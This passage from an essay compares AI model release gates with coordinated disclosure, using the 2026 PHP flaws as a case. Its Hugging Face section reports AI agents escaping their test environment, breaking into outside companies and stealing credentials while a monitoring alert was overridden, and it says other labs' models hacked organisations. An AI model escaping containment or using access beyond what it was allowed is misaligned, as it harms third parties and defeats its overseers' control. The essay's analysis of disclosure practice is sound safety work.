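| Benchmark | At least 334 of 400 tasks | 336 | 331, within the agreed 10 tasks | Met | Not allowed |
| Partners | At least 10 of 15 still using it after eight weeks of paying | 9 | Not checked | **Not met**, so the weights stay private | Not allowed |
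| Lead over the previous model | At least 12 more tasks, and too many to put down to chance | 18 more | Not checked: the team did not rerun the previous model | Met | None |

An ordinary card would probably report "84% on our coding benchmark". A customer reading the table also learns that the model passed by two tasks, that an outside team got a slightly lower score, and that six of the fifteen companies that tried it stopped using it. The "not checked" entries also show the customer which results rest on the developer's word alone.

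Below the table, the developer gives the registration date, the hash of the tested file, the number of runs on the 400 tasks, and who paid the outside team. If the new model had led by only ten tasks and the chief executive had waived the criterion for that lead, the last two entries in the criterion's row would be "Not met" and "Waived by the chief executive until 1 March", with a link to the reason.

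The developer should add rows to the table but never overwrite them. If it tries again with thirty new companies and enough of them stay, the second attempt gets its own row under the first. If the first row were overwritten, a customer who opened the card a year later would see that the model had passed everything, but not that it took two attempts.

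## Responsible disclosure compared with a gate

A gate and the card that reports its results can cover only the flaws found before release. Outsiders find many of the others later. Coordinated disclosure, often called responsible disclosure, governs who hears about these flaws and when.

### From report to publication

In software security, coordinated disclosure usually has five steps.

1. The finder privately reports the flaw to whoever maintains the software.
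2. The maintainer acknowledges the report. PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises volunteers to reply quickly even if they have nothing substantial to say yet, and to promise only a date they can meet.
3. The maintainer checks the report and writes a fix. PHP is a programming language that much of the web runs on. Its security team gives no verdict until one of its members has read the report and tried to reproduce the flaw, as Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains.
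4. The two sides work towards a deadline. Companies that distribute the software often get the fix early, under an embargo, so that they can prepare their own updates.
5. The maintainer releases the fix and publishes the details. If the deadline passes without a fix, the finder may publish anyway.

The embargo depends on trust. Participants label messages to show who may read them, from only the named recipients to anyone, but these labels have no legal force, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

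Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix each flaw it reports. If the vendor fixes the flaw in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes them on day 90. The team added the 30 days in 2021 because updating can take days or weeks in complex corporate networks (The Record, 2021). In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team also publishes a short notice within about a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor. The notice lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days end.

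Without a deadline, a vendor can put off a fix indefinitely. Nobody outside knows about the flaw, so no customer complains, and meanwhile an attacker may find it. By early 2020 vendors were fixing 97.7% of Project Zero's reports in time, according to Security Magazine. That doesn't prove the deadline was responsible, since there was no comparison group without one. Publishing the remaining 2.3% puts some users at risk, but vendors would soon ignore a deadline that the team never enforced.

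### When the flaw is in a model

A programmer can often remove a software flaw by changing code. A model's tendency to give in to a certain kind of prompt is spread across its parameters, so the developer has to retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, and either fix may only make the failure less frequent. OpenAI could fix GPT-4o's sycophancy quickly because it still had an older version without the fault. A developer with no such version may reach the 90-day disclosure deadline with nothing to offer users except a warning. For an open-weight model, even a good fix reaches only the people who download the new weights.

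The same flaw can affect many models at once. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. It found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same weakness, so the finder has to notify each company separately. The reporting forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the 12 channels accept anonymous reports, and only two ask whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, which the recipient needs to know to decide what to fix first. Many AI researchers didn't know the channels existed.

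To test a safeguard, a researcher usually has to try to get around it, and terms of use commonly forbid that. Someone who reports a flaw may therefore be admitting to a breach and could lose their account. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. The promise can't cover everything, because merely possessing some evidence, such as sexual images of children that a model has generated, may be a crime.

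Longpre and others argued in 2025 that AI flaw reporting was badly fragmented. *FLARE-AI* builds on that work and accepts reports of any kind of flaw, whether or not anyone could exploit it maliciously. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) draws on earlier work to propose standard report templates, rules of engagement for testers, safe harbour, and coordination centres that forward each report to everyone who subscribes to its label. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3".

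Developers have adopted part of responsible disclosure. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have a reporting form, but it covers only their own systems. All three also helped to develop FLARE-AI, a form with six required fields that can send one report to many developers, agencies and databases. Several of the organisations involved have promised to connect their systems to it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and they consider AI flaw reporting decades behind software flaw reporting. Developers have been more willing to accept reports than to pass them to rivals, unsurprisingly, because sharing a flaw gives a competitor a chance to look safer.

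### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An outside audit in 2024 found the first signs of a memory flaw in PHP. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that no fix followed because the security team worked by consensus and feared shipping the wrong repair, and nobody yet knew how an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server. Work stalled and restarted for months, and no deadline seems to have forced a decision.

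AI has made repairs more urgent. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools, at the PHP Foundation's request, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). On 11 August a Calif researcher and OpenAI's researchers each found a way to exploit the same flaw in PHP. The repair required major changes to PHP's engine, and the maintainers planned to release it on 22 October, 72 days after the discovery and within Project Zero's limit.

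Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) retells the Foundation's account of what happened instead. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the identification numbers of two flaws began to circulate online, along with false claims about their severity and the release time. At 19:30 PHP published a notice and brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 on 21 October. Half an hour after the notice, Calif accidentally published a video of its demonstration, and copies spread after the firm deleted it. At 07:41 on 21 October, Chainguard, a security company that had received the fix under embargo, published software containing it, more than six hours before the scheduled release.

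These breaches had different causes. One of the first people to post the identification numbers was a consultant with no connection to the project, who says a contact told them there was no embargo. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that Chainguard's chief executive defended his decision by saying he had consulted several researchers and had released the fix to everyone, not only to customers. The Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. I find the Foundation's argument stronger, because an embargo doesn't protect users if any recipient may end it on its own judgement. But advance notice also carries a risk, since each extra distributor that receives the fix could leak it.

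Somebody may have known about the PHP flaws even earlier. Amazon traced one attempt to exploit them to 17 October, three days before the public leak, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). It isn't clear how that person got the information.

Organisations took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. Three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attack attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought people had overestimated the threat. But by mid-November, researchers had documented several campaigns against firewalls and security gateways. On 19 November, 29 days after the release, more than half of the 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched, according to Censys, a scanning company cited in Cybernews' *PHP won't let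 admins catch a break* (2026). The true share is uncertain, because an expert at another security firm told ITPro that outside scans had given misleading answers in both directions. If the Censys figure is even roughly right, slow updating exposed far more servers than the leak did, and Project Zero's extra 30 days would have been too short for most of them. AI makes that delay more dangerous because, as Hackaday notes, it can cut the time from a published detail to a working attack to hours.

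### Who learned of the Hugging Face breach, and when

The PHP flaws were found before they had done any known harm. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face needed to know at once, whether or not anyone had a fix. The dates below come mainly from Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, who reconstructed them from a talk by OpenAI, and from Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

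| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned something |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Models in testing reach the open internet | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the evaluation continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 4 July | After an outage, OpenAI repairs a flaw in another company's software | That company |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that AI agents have broken in | The public |
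| 19 July | OpenAI starts to investigate a wider intrusion into its own systems | OpenAI's investigators |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and hears that it already has | Both companies, that the two cases are one |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report that includes the warnings from May and June | The public |

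Hugging Face found the breach itself and announced it four days before OpenAI knew that its own models were the cause. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July, still unaware of this. Once it knew, it acted quickly and told the public within a day. The earlier stage was slow, with 51 days between the first escape to the internet and Hugging Face's announcement. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, recount that OpenAI accepts in its report, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

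Ordinary disclosure rules would not have helped much here. A deadline such as Project Zero's starts when a finder files a report, and in May there was no known victim to notify. The better trigger is the first sign that a model has left its test environment. The developer should then stop the test, find out which outside systems the model could have reached, and warn their owners before finishing its investigation. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that stops the activity if staff can't quickly rule out a serious breach, but stopping a model does not fulfil the separate duty to warn outsiders. Constantin also points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work.

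Other developers had similar incidents, and the timing of their disclosures varied widely. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic announced that its systems had hacked three unnamed organisations. Google disclosed on 18 September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. The delay was at least 110 days, longer than Google's own Project Zero gives vendors to fix a flaw. Google may have told the three companies sooner, but it had no public deadline for disclosure.

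### Opposite defaults

| | Coordinated disclosure | Release gate |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Somebody discovers a flaw | The developer plans a release |
| Who usually starts it | An outsider | The developer |
| What happens if the developer does nothing | The flaw becomes public at the deadline | The artifact stays at its present stage |
| Main danger | Attackers learn of the flaw before users have a fix | Nobody tested for the fault that matters |

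If the developer does nothing, a disclosure deadline leads to publication, while a gate stays closed. Either way, the developer is worse off for not acting. Disclosure needs a deadline because people are already using the artifact, and secrecy leaves them exposed. A gate should never open automatically on a date, because people at the next stage aren't exposed until it opens.

A developer needs both a release gate and responsible disclosure. The PHP flaw survived years of releases, and a gate could have caught it only if someone had thought to test for it. Disclosure can catch faults that nobody anticipated, but it starts after users have begun relying on the artifact.

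### Disclosure rules inside the invented gate

The developer of the invented coding model can add a blocking criterion: the release version has no confirmed serious flaw still open. It has to define "serious" in advance, for example as a flaw that exposes users' private data or destroys their files. Someone outside the training team also needs to confirm each repair, or the easiest way to pass would be to downgrade the flaw. An unexamined report counts as open only until a person has tried to reproduce it. Otherwise anyone could block a launch by sending in a stream of worthless reports, which is a realistic worry now that AI can write them. The PHP Foundation says its reviewers face a large volume of reports, some of them wrong, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026).

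This criterion should apply to moves to a wider stage, not to every update. PHP releases security fixes every four weeks. If an unfixed serious flaw had blocked all of these releases from August to October, users would have missed other fixes while still running the flawed version.

A public gate table could also reveal a secret flaw. The developer can instead publish a short notice like Project Zero's, stating only that the criterion is not met, when the report arrived and when the details are due. Customers then know that the developer has a deadline, though attackers also learn that a flaw exists, which may encourage them to look for it.

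The gate also requires a working reporting channel before the first outsider gets access. The channel needs a named person who answers within three working days, a safe harbour for testers who follow the published rules, and a promise to tell other developers if their models may share the flaw. The developer tests the channel by having a friend of the company send in a report and seeing whether anyone replies. People who download weights may never create an account, so the developer also needs a public page where anyone can look up warnings by the file's hash.

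Finally, a confirmed serious flaw also reopens the gate. Suppose the model is still only a hosted product, and one of the partner companies reports that the model sometimes copies passwords from private code into public files. The developer confirms the report, warns its customers and marks the criterion "not met". It then has 90 days to retrain the model. Retraining produces new weights, so the whole gate starts again. If the developer has no fix by day 90, the weights stay private and the partner publishes the details, which lets customers protect themselves or leave.
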